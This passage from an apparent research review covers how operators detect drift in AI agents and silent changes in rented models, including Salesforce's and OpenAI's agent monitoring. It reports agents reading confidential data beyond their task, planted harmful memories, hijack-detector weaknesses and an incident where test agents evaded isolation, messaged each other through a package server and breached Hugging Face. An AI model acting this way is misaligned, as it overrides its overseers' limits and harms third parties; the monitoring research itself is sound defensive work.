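The checks also helped repair failed runs. When the agent went back to an earlier step and learned which check it had failed, it recovered 45 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent when it simply tried again. The first method raised overall task success from 52 to 73 per cent.

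### Agents that exceed their authority

Cao and colleagues looked for failures that checking the final answer would miss. In one case, a user asks for a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. One agent reads the report and emails the summary. Another also opens confidential board minutes and adds next quarter's budget plans to the summary. Both deliver the requested summary, and only the log of tool calls shows how the second agent got its extra material.

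The team built its 648 cases in three stages:

1. **Scenario:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from one of 746 published agent skills and wrote a task with a permitted route and at least five tempting violations.
2. **Simulated tools:** A model turned the scenario into working code and a list of forbidden tool calls.
3. **Trial runs:** Two models attempted each task four times. The task passed if at least one run made all the required calls and at least two of the eight crossed the boundary.

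A model revised tasks that failed, and people reviewed the 314 of 647 that still failed after three rounds.

The trial stage may have affected the comparison between models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two trial models, later had the highest violation rate of the 13 models, at 61 per cent. Part of that rate could come from choosing tasks on which it had already gone wrong.

A person who audited 20 of the finished tasks found a workable permitted route in only 14. However, for 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run across eight models and up to 32 attempts per task succeeded without a violation, so the agents could have complied in most cases.

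Reading too much data was the most common violation for nearly every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 45 per cent of runs, while each of the other types (using a forbidden tool, widening the task and carrying on too long) appeared in 13 to 15 per cent. Excess reading tended to happen in the first half of a run, and the other violations later. An operator could therefore limit what an agent reads at the start and check near the end whether it should stop.

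Low violation rates can be misleading. Llama 4 Maverick crossed the boundary in only 3 per cent of runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of its tasks. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was made to plan its work before acting, its violation rate fell from 61 to 8 per cent, but its success rate among compliant runs also fell, from 94 to 23 per cent. An operator whose agent suddenly stops breaking rules should check that it is still completing its tasks.

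Cao and colleagues also tried to find out why agents first crossed the line. Three language models read 600 runs containing violations, and by majority vote they classified 97 per cent of first violations as attempts to advance the task. The judges agreed with each other 92.4 per cent of the time, which sounds convincing. But Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.045 on a scale where 1 is perfect:

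$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.045 implies that $P_e$ was about 92.0 per cent. It was this high because judges who give nearly every case the same label will usually agree, whatever they read. When one label dominates, kappa can be low even if the judges agree often, and another measure that handles this differently gave 0.921. The annotation therefore supports a modest claim that most first violations looked useful for the task.

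It offers much less support for any explanation of why the agents acted as they did. The judges barely agreed when they labelled what had gone wrong (kappa = 0.085), and no person checked their labels. An operator can use the tool-call log to show that an agent read the board minutes, but shouldn't rely on a model's explanation of why it did so.

### Behaviour, content and unfamiliar tools

Matching calls against a list works only if somebody has written the list. Abbasi and colleagues instead tested detectors that learn from examples. They studied agents that outsiders had hijacked, but the detectors read the same records an operator would use to look for drift.

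The team trained most of its detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, including banking and medicine. The simplest detector used ten features of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the share of calls that write data. Others also tracked which tools the agent called, or in what order. Two processed the full content of each step. The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It receives the tool names and arguments but not the results, and the researchers did not train it on either dataset.

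They then tested the detectors on a domain whose tools were all new, and on recorded runs from a separate benchmark, AgentDojo. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

| Detector | Familiar tools | New domain, all tools new | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 |
| Behaviour and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 |
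| Content, as word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.980–0.996 | 0.520 |
| Content, as step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.904–0.959 | 0.481 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.829–0.925 | 0.930 |

Knowing the tool sequence clearly improved detection when the tools were familiar but worsened it when they were new, because the detector had never learned how to handle unknown names. A separate test hid a growing share of tool names. Detectors using behaviour alone began to outperform those using behaviour and tool counts when between a quarter and a half of the calls involved unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, the sequence detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Hiding some names at random during training largely solved this problem, keeping the rate between 5 and 7 per cent.

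An operator that connects its agent to several new systems at once could therefore be left without a working detector when it most needs one. The fix takes little effort, but someone has to apply it before the new tools are connected.

The detectors that read content scored almost perfectly on synthetic runs but worse on a different benchmark, AgentDojo. One reason is that the synthetic runs contained accidental clues. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of harmless training runs but in under 5 per cent of attacked ones, so a detector could use it to tell them apart without learning anything about hijacked agents. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on some AgentDojo tasks and tested on others, which shows that AgentDojo was learnable.

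As in the study that moved a monitor between models, local data restored much of the performance. But these detectors need labelled examples of attacks, which most institutions would struggle to collect, whereas the step-by-step monitor needs only healthy runs.

AlignmentCheck was the only detector that ranked the AgentDojo runs well, perhaps because comparing an action with the user's request depends less on the details of a dataset. Its developer, Meta, had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be optimistic. Even though it ranked these runs well, most of its alarms would be false if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. On AgentDojo, only about 10 per cent of alarms would be true with Llama as the underlying model, and 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, only 5 per cent would be true with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

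Adjusting the threshold to local traffic reduces false alarms somewhat. The detector that combined behaviour and tool counts had a false-alarm rate of between 50 and 72 per cent in new domains. A threshold based on 200 unlabelled local runs reduced this to between 22 and 31 per cent on average, which would still be far too high for daily use.

### Drift from stored memory

Replaying a run without a suspicious note can show whether the note caused a wrong payment. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this test and trained a model to predict its result, because replaying every run would be too slow.

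The agents used Gemma 4 12B, DeepSeek V4 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna and retrieved four memories at a time. The data came from three benchmarks containing planted harmful memories. For each memory, the researchers restored the agent to the moment before it acted, had a language model remove any suspicious instruction from that memory, and ran the task again. They did this three times and recorded by majority vote whether the next action changed, a successful attack or policy violation disappeared, or a failed task succeeded.

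A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, then learned to predict those outcomes from the request, the run so far and the retrieved memories. With agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, its AUROC was between 0.833 and 0.941 across the three benchmarks. The best general-purpose model tested on the same task, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, scored between 0.729 and 0.847.

Even so, most flags could be false. On the hardest benchmark, about 4 per cent of memories caused drift, and the detector caught 55 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96.

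The experiment also shows that the history of the run matters. When Pan and colleagues removed it and left only the task and the memories, the AUROC on one benchmark fell from 0.939 to 0.866. When they scrambled the order of the history instead, it fell to 0.714. An operator that stores the agent's memories but discards its traces would therefore be less able to tell which memory did the damage.

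As a defence, the system had a language model rewrite every flagged memory before the agent used it. In the most severe test, this cut successful attacks from 77 to 3 per cent and raised task success from 12 to 56 per cent, while adding an average of 1.5 seconds per task. The threshold for rewriting a memory was very low, though, at an estimated risk of 3.3 per cent. Task success collapsed at an even lower threshold, where the system rewrote nearly every memory.

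All the harmful memories in these benchmarks were planted, so the results don't show how often ordinary notes cause an agent to misbehave. The experiments also changed only one memory at a time. If the accounts-payable agent had a dozen notes praising the same supplier, removing any one of them might change nothing, even though together they had caused it to skip a check.

### Long sessions and lost instructions

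Agents can also lose track of instructions during a long session. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes "persona drift", in which coding agents forget a user's constraints, repeat mistakes the user has already pointed out or claim agreements that never happened. Wang makes the tool that the paper evaluates.

Compass compares each prompt from the user with short descriptions of good and bad working habits:

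$$\mathrm{drift}(q)=\mathrm{score}^{+}(q)-\mathrm{score}^{-}(q)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, and the two scores are its average similarity to the three closest good descriptions and to the three closest bad ones. If the result is clearly negative, the software adds a warning to the agent's context.

Compass is limited because it scores only what the user wrote. If a user asks the agent to tidy a file and the agent deletes it, the prompt still looks harmless. Compass can warn that a request resembles earlier requests that led to trouble, but it can't show that the agent's behaviour has changed.

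The headline accuracy is also weaker than it looks. On 100 invented prompts, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.79 when Wang rewrote general maxims as descriptions of specific tasks, and then to 0.84 with a better model for comparing texts. Wang acknowledges that the final rise, to 0.92, came from adding examples based on prompts that the tool had got wrong in the same test. The abstract reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the section describing that test lists the results as forthcoming.

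In a test with six other models, the warnings significantly reduced fabrication but had no significant overall effect on three other behaviours. Prompt records may therefore help prevent some failures, but there is little evidence that they can detect drift in the agent itself.

Long sessions create another risk when the software summarises earlier messages to save space, because the summary may leave out an instruction. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, cite earlier work in which agents lost constraints in this way, and propose two measures for detecting it. "Closure" asks whether the text that one turn passes on is the text that the next turn receives, after allowing for any declared change such as a summary. "Contribution" asks how much a message helps to predict the next one:

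$$\varepsilon_A=\frac{I(A;S'\mid S)}{H(S'\mid S)}$$

$H(S'\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the next message $S'$ once the earlier message $S$ is known, and $I(A;S'\mid S)$ is how much of that uncertainty the message between them, $A$, removes. A value near 0 would mean the reply had little to do with the message before it.

The researchers calculated these measures for 58 conversations between a person and a model, 8 between two models and 2,171 between people. When they replaced each message with one from elsewhere in the same conversation, contribution fell by 87 to 92 per cent, so the measure responds to the link between a message and its reply. However, only 25 of the 58 human–model conversations gave a usable reading for the model's side, and all 58 came from one author.

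None of these records contained a lost or summarised message, and Hafez and colleagues say that they have not validated a detector. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent contacted ineligible people far more often when its instructions omitted the eligibility rules, which hints at what losing an instruction could do. But that agent never had the rules, and one that loses them partway through a session might behave differently.

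To test for this loss, an operator needs both the text from before the summary and the text the model received afterwards. If the accounts-payable agent's original context required a clerk to confirm new bank details and the summary left out that rule, a simple search could find the omission before the next payment. An operator that keeps only the summary would have no sign that the rule had existed.

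### Matching drift to records

The table includes failures that lasted for only one run.

| Type of drift | Records that exposed it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loops and repeated tool errors | Step telemetry, including tool results (Dubey) | Planted failures, mostly in small models |
| Sudden change of goal | Step telemetry, or steps read by a judge (Dubey) | Slow changes escaped the step monitors |
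| Missing steps and wrong totals | Tool calls and results compared with the final answer (Dubey) | Suits only tasks with checkable answers |
| Use of data or tools beyond authority | Names and arguments of tool calls (Cao and colleagues) | Requires a list of violations |
| Hijacking | Tool calls compared with the user's request (Abbasi and colleagues) | Mostly false alarms when attacks are rare |
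| Harmful memory | Retrieved memories and the history of the run (Pan and colleagues) | Planted memories, changed one at a time |
| Persona drift | User prompts (Wang) | Does not measure the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions lost in a summary | Text before and after the summary (Hafez and colleagues) | Proposed measure, not tested on this fault |

The experiments provide little evidence of how well these methods would work over months. A monitor calibrated in January might raise twice as many false alarms in March, when the office closes its annual accounts. Even at the 17 per cent false-alarm rate that Dubey measured under matched conditions, an agent with 100 healthy runs a day would trigger about 17 false alarms, and staff might soon stop reading them. Cao and colleagues repeated their tasks four times in the same simulated setting and found stable violation rates, but they did not test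 whether an agent would cross more boundaries after half a year of new tools and edited instructions.

Real changes also overlap. In one month, an institution might replace the model, shorten the instructions and take on a new group of suppliers, while the agent's memory keeps growing. The experiments mostly introduced one fault at a time, so they can't show whether a detector would find a harmful change among several harmless ones.

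A better test would follow agents through ordinary work for six months and log every known change. Reviewers who couldn't see the alarms would score a random sample of runs each week, which would also reveal drift that the detector had missed. If each agent drifted once during the six months, and half of those cases set off an alarm, the test would need about 96 agents to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points.

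## Tracking unannounced changes in the underlying model

An operator can log every change it makes to an agent and still have no record of a change to the model. Many institutions rent a model that runs on a supplier's computers and use it through an online interface (an API). The supplier can replace or adjust the model at any time, and the version fields in a trace show this only if the model's name also changes.

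To catch the other changes, an operator can send the model a probe, a fixed test input repeated at regular intervals. If the input and settings stay the same but the responses shift by more than chance would explain, the model or the systems that serve it have changed.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study and its successors

The best-known early demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent.

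The responses suggest that GPT-4 had largely stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, rather than become worse at mathematics. Its average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June. The June version also called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50 per cent on a test where half the numbers are prime.

The study is weaker evidence of unannounced change, because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a closer case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single API name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

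Two tests can't show when a change happened, and interpreting them requires a measure of how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The 2023 study came close to this by asking the same version its questions again, and Kaplan reports that the answers disagreed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. But GPT-4 changed 68 per cent of its answers on a second number task between March and June, too many for random variation to be a plausible explanation.

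Running a full set of test questions several times a day is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers later looked for probes cheap enough to run all the time.

### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text, which are much more informative than the text alone. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the model still usually answers "Yes", but the change is clear from the logarithms.

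Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with its log probabilities.
2. Collect ten such replies and average the log probability of each token.
3. Collect ten more replies at a later date and average them in the same way.
4. Calculate how far the averages have moved.
5. Shuffle all 20 replies into two random groups and repeat the calculation, many times over. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

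The measure in the fourth step is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens observed, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the earlier and later averages for token $i$. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.8 and −2.9 in January, and −0.8, −1.5 and −2.9 in February. Then $S$ is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.2. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles reached 0.2, the p-value would be 0.002.

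The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is unchanged. Providers batch each request with other customers' requests and may send successive requests to different machines. Both practices slightly change the arithmetic.

A one-letter prompt can be enough to test a large model because most changes, such as further training, alter numbers throughout the model. In the researchers' tests, longer prompts of up to 33 tokens raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

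Chauvin and colleagues then made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them a little more, deleting some of their parameters or adding random noise. They compared their method with two others. One checks a model's answers to 100 algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares longer replies to 25 prompts.

| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
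| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap, so the overall lead over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting small changes: it reliably detected the deletion of about one parameter in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so gathering ten new replies takes ten hours.

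The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to many suppliers' endpoints, each an address at which one supplier serves one model. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded there returned log probabilities. Suppliers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

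### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, B3IT, which needs only the text of the reply. It relies on "border inputs", for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, makes these inputs sensitive. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by $\delta$, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature $T$ is

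$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, $p$ is 0.5 at any temperature. If a tiny update gives one token a lead of 0.01, $p$ rises to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, a change that would take a huge number of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises to 0.99995, and the model gives the same answer almost every time. For an ordinary input, where one token leads by a wide margin, the answer at low temperature is the same before and after the update.

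To find border inputs, the operator sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. For each later check, the researchers sent five prompts three times each.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. If the prompts are independent, the chance of all five doing so is about one in 1,000.

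On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs on 78 per cent of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried, so B3IT works on many endpoints where log-probability tracking can't.

### Fixed prompts as fingerprints

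Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so an operator may have to search for new ones after every change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by sending the same ordinary prompts to every endpoint. Their tool, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests, turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the resulting distributions with those from an earlier set. It accumulates evidence across checks, much as the betting test does.

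In controlled tests, the tool detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a reduction in numerical precision, each at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper comes largely from Project VAIL, which makes the tool. It gives no AUROC to compare with the other methods.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a much smaller fingerprint. Their five prompts ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the operator can record 50 choices per prompt and compare them with stored results using a chi-squared test. For the four current models whose costs the researchers calculated, each audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more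 than 99.5 per cent of the time. Collecting the stored results takes 5,000 requests, which cost at most $0.96.

Miao and colleagues tested for resellers that swap one model for another, which is a bigger change than most updates. Their test also raised alarms when only the model's settings differed. With DeepSeek Flash, adding an instruction to answer directly, in lower case or in a particular format set off an alarm in at least 99 per cent of audits. An operator therefore has to hold its own settings constant, and even then an alarm might mean that the supplier has edited a hidden instruction rather than changed the model.

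| Method | What the supplier must return | Requests per check | Approximate yearly cost | Best evidence of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | $0.14, at one request an hour | AUROC 0.915 on mostly small changes |
| B3IT | Text | 15 | $2.20, checked hourly | AUROC 0.90 on mostly small changes |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Not reported | Most test changes found at the next check |
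| Multiple-choice fingerprint | Text | 250 | $1 to $18, checked daily | Over 99.5 per cent correct on swapped models |

The costs are based on different models' prices, so only large differences between them are meaningful. An operator should probably use log probabilities if the supplier returns them, and try B3IT if not. Fixed fingerprints are more useful for comparing two suppliers that claim to serve the same model.

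### Field measurements and how far suppliers confirmed them

In the largest field measurement, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking, sending hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 suppliers for more than four months and collecting over 1.7 million replies. They compared each run of 24 replies with the next and reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This rule reduces false alarms, but it would also miss small changes and perhaps ones that a supplier introduced gradually over several weeks.

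The study found 37 suspected changes, spread across 29 of the endpoints it monitored. It added and dropped endpoints over time, so it followed each for less than three months on average. The rate was about 0.86 suspected changes per monitored endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers point out that users might expect these models to be the most stable, since the published files don't change. The sample was mostly open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance, but the rates also differ. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly serve closed models, had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other suppliers.

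No supplier confirmed any of the 37 shifts. The researchers had asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count therefore measures how often outputs shifted abruptly, but gives little evidence of why. One shift was probably a superficial change in how the supplier divided text into tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. Two others appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the 37 are not all separate events.

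Providers' own accounts support some of the changes that smaller studies detected. B3IT checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so the model itself may not have changed.

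### Why suppliers change models

Suppliers change the model behind a name partly because they retire old models and redirect customers to newer ones, as Together AI did. They also keep a familiar name so that customers' software still works. DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten successive releases over 19 months, and Google says its auto-updated names always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model.

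Researchers suggest other reasons for unannounced changes, including faster software or hardware, defences against new ways of tricking the model, and saving money with lower-precision versions or lighter models at busy times. These two money-saving measures would worry customers most, but neither study that proposes them cites a supplier admitting to them. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

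### What suppliers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other companies' models. The nine averaged 44 per cent on a disclosure scale, from 22 per cent for Meta to about 62 per cent for OpenAI and 63 per cent for Cohere.

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated model names | 9 |
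| Publish a changelog | 8 |
| Document a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Describe changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| State which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

An operator can usually find out that a new model exists, but not that an existing one now behaves differently. Pinning a dated version is still the simplest precaution where the supplier allows it, but suppliers can change hidden instructions, safety filters and routing without changing the model, and they eventually retire old versions.

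One person did the scoring, although the co-author checked the evidence afterwards. The study also measured what companies disclose, not how many updates they make, so it can't show what share of updates go unannounced.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for regulators to adopt. A large shift in the model's capability or refusals would require the company to evaluate it again. A measurable drift in the model's responses to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the hidden instructions, filters, routing or tools would require a logged disclosure within a fixed time. The component trigger would probably help operators most, because it would give them a dated entry to compare with their own change log. The other two depend on thresholds that nobody has agreed on, and the paper's own numbers are only illustrations.

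They also recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either outright or through broad clauses about competing products. A supplier is unlikely to enforce such a clause against an accounts-payable office that sends it the letter "x" every hour, but getting permission in the contract would be sensible.

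### What probes add to ordinary logs

A probe's input never changes, so changes in workload can't affect its results as they do ordinary logs. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's share of payment writes triples in a week. If the probe results changed on the Monday of that week, the model may well be the cause, but if they didn't, the operator should first check the invoices, instructions and permissions.

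A probe sent straight to the model can't detect changes in the rest of the agent, because it bypasses the agent's instructions, memory and connectors and needs none of its permissions. If an employee deleted the rule about matching orders, or an administrator doubled the payment limit, the probe results would stay the same.

Probes can also miss changes in the model. A test of the first token may miss a change that shortens long answers, because the first token can stay the same. A supplier could also recognise the probes and send them to the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would discourage this.

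Needless alarms are likely to be a more common problem, because a method that can detect a single step of further training will also detect many changes that don't affect the agent's work. For example, a new type of chip might shift the model's next-token probabilities after "x" while the agent still pays the right suppliers the right amounts.

To find out whether a change matters, the operator needs a second kind of probe, such as 200 old invoices with known correct outcomes, which it runs through the whole agent in a test system. The operator has to run this probe before the change as well, because it usually can't go back to a rented model that the supplier has replaced. The full run tests the agent's instructions and tools as well as the model. It is slower and more expensive than a one-letter probe, so it makes sense to run it at regular intervals and again whenever the one-letter probe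 raises an alarm.

The result of this second test can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's replies to test questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked normal even when 75 per cent of the advice was harmful, and changed visibly only at 90 per cent. With reasoning off, its replies grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. If an operator tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, drift that was already in the model could first appear in live work.

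## Production monitoring and incidents: what the records showed

When drift first appears in live work, an operator has to find it in the records of that work. Salesforce and OpenAI have both described how they search such records. Salesforce monitors agents that its customers build, and OpenAI monitors agents that its own staff run. The monitoring results are each company's own claims. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the investigations that followed give an unusually full account of which records existed and how long people took to understand them.

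### Behaviour analytics for employees and agents

Companies have long used software called user and entity behaviour analytics to find stolen accounts and dishonest staff. The software learns each employee's habits from access records and raises an alarm when they change. If a clerk in Leeds normally works from nine to five, a login from another country at three in the morning would trigger an alarm.

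Working hours and location are much less useful for an agent than for a person. The accounts-payable agent may run at three in the morning because somebody scheduled it then, and its requests come from a data centre wherever the clerk is. The time is still worth checking if the agent has a fixed timetable, because a run outside it needs an explanation. The operator can also check where the person who started the run logged in.

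Speed causes a similar problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to watch for machine identities that behave like a very fast, tireless human. This is good advice for an account that only runs a nightly backup, but an agent normally behaves this way. A limit of 50 files an hour might catch a clerk who copies records before leaving for a competitor, but an agent could exceed it every day within minutes of starting its normal work.

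Salesforce built its system around measures of data access: which records the agent reads, how many it reads, and how often agents normally access them.

### Salesforce's 1.8 million prompts and 30 alerts

Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at a security conference in March, described how Salesforce reduces about 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. According to a summary of the talk's transcript, published under the same title (2026), the prompts come from 55,000 customer organisations, which run more than 12,000 different agents on a given day.

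Salesforce works from metadata because the prompts belong to its customers. It measures how often an agent queries the database in a session, what share of the available data the agent reads, how rarely agents use the fields it reads, and whether those fields hold personal information. It compares the session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation.

The agent's baseline is the new part, and the speakers found that it produced considerably fewer false alarms than the user's baseline alone, because an agent's work varies less than a person's. Suppose a clerk who normally looks up one supplier at a time asks an agent for 5,000 supplier records. The request is unusual for the clerk, but it is probably harmless if the agent produces the same list for somebody every month. Someone should look into it if the agent has never read more than ten records at once.

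The speakers also argue that unusual readings will rarely appear on all three baselines at once by chance. That would be true if the readings were independent, but one event can affect all of them. A customer that buys a competitor and imports its records will produce unusual readings for its users, its agents and the whole organisation in the same week.

Scoring the complexity of each database query failed to identify data theft. The team had expected thieves to write complicated queries, but the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent. Simple counts of calls and of visits to sensitive data worked better. Salesforce also found that its early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent was responsible. Its engineers had to add those identifiers before anyone could tell a busy employee from a misused agent.

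The figure of fewer than 30 alerts a day partly reflects how many alerts staff can handle, because the team adjusted its detection settings to produce the volume it wanted. The count also excludes failures the system missed, so there may have been 30 or more failures a day. At the time of the talk, Salesforce was still working on a way to score whether past alerts had been correct.

Reviewing a random sample of sessions that raised no alert would help, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 3,000 random prompts and found nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 1,800 failed prompts a day. Salesforce can't read the prompts, so its customers would have to check them.

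The design also suits sudden misuse better than slow drift. The system adds each day's sessions to its baseline, so gradual change can come to look normal. Alerts for a new agent are unreliable for about the first 14 days. If each redesign restarts the baseline, an agent redesigned monthly would have unreliable alerts nearly half the time. Alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours after a session because the system processes sessions in batches. Salesforce wants to score sessions as they happen and shut down extreme ones automatically, but only after the system has caught attacks staged by an internal team.

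The speakers consider fixed rules inadequate because every customer's agents are different. This is reasonable for a platform company, which doesn't know what each agent is for, but customers who do can still write rules for their own agents.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's monitors are language models that examine an agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the order of its actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI says it had long monitored internal coding agents and long-running sessions this way. However, it had focused on coding and paid less attention to research workloads, where the breach began.

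OpenAI is extending the monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and to page someone at any hour in the most severe cases. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI has not shown how often it meets these targets.

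OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached the other company. That is plausible, but OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. A replay of one known breach also can't show how many harmless research runs the monitor would flag. That number matters under the new policy because every alarm that staff can't quickly dismiss stops an experiment.

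OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a customer feature in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Separately, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions of its commercial coding product. An operator that takes its baseline from a bare test system may therefore learn little about how the same model behaves in the finished product.

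### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents in the July breach were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But the agents exchanged messages through an internal server that supplies software packages. They also reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

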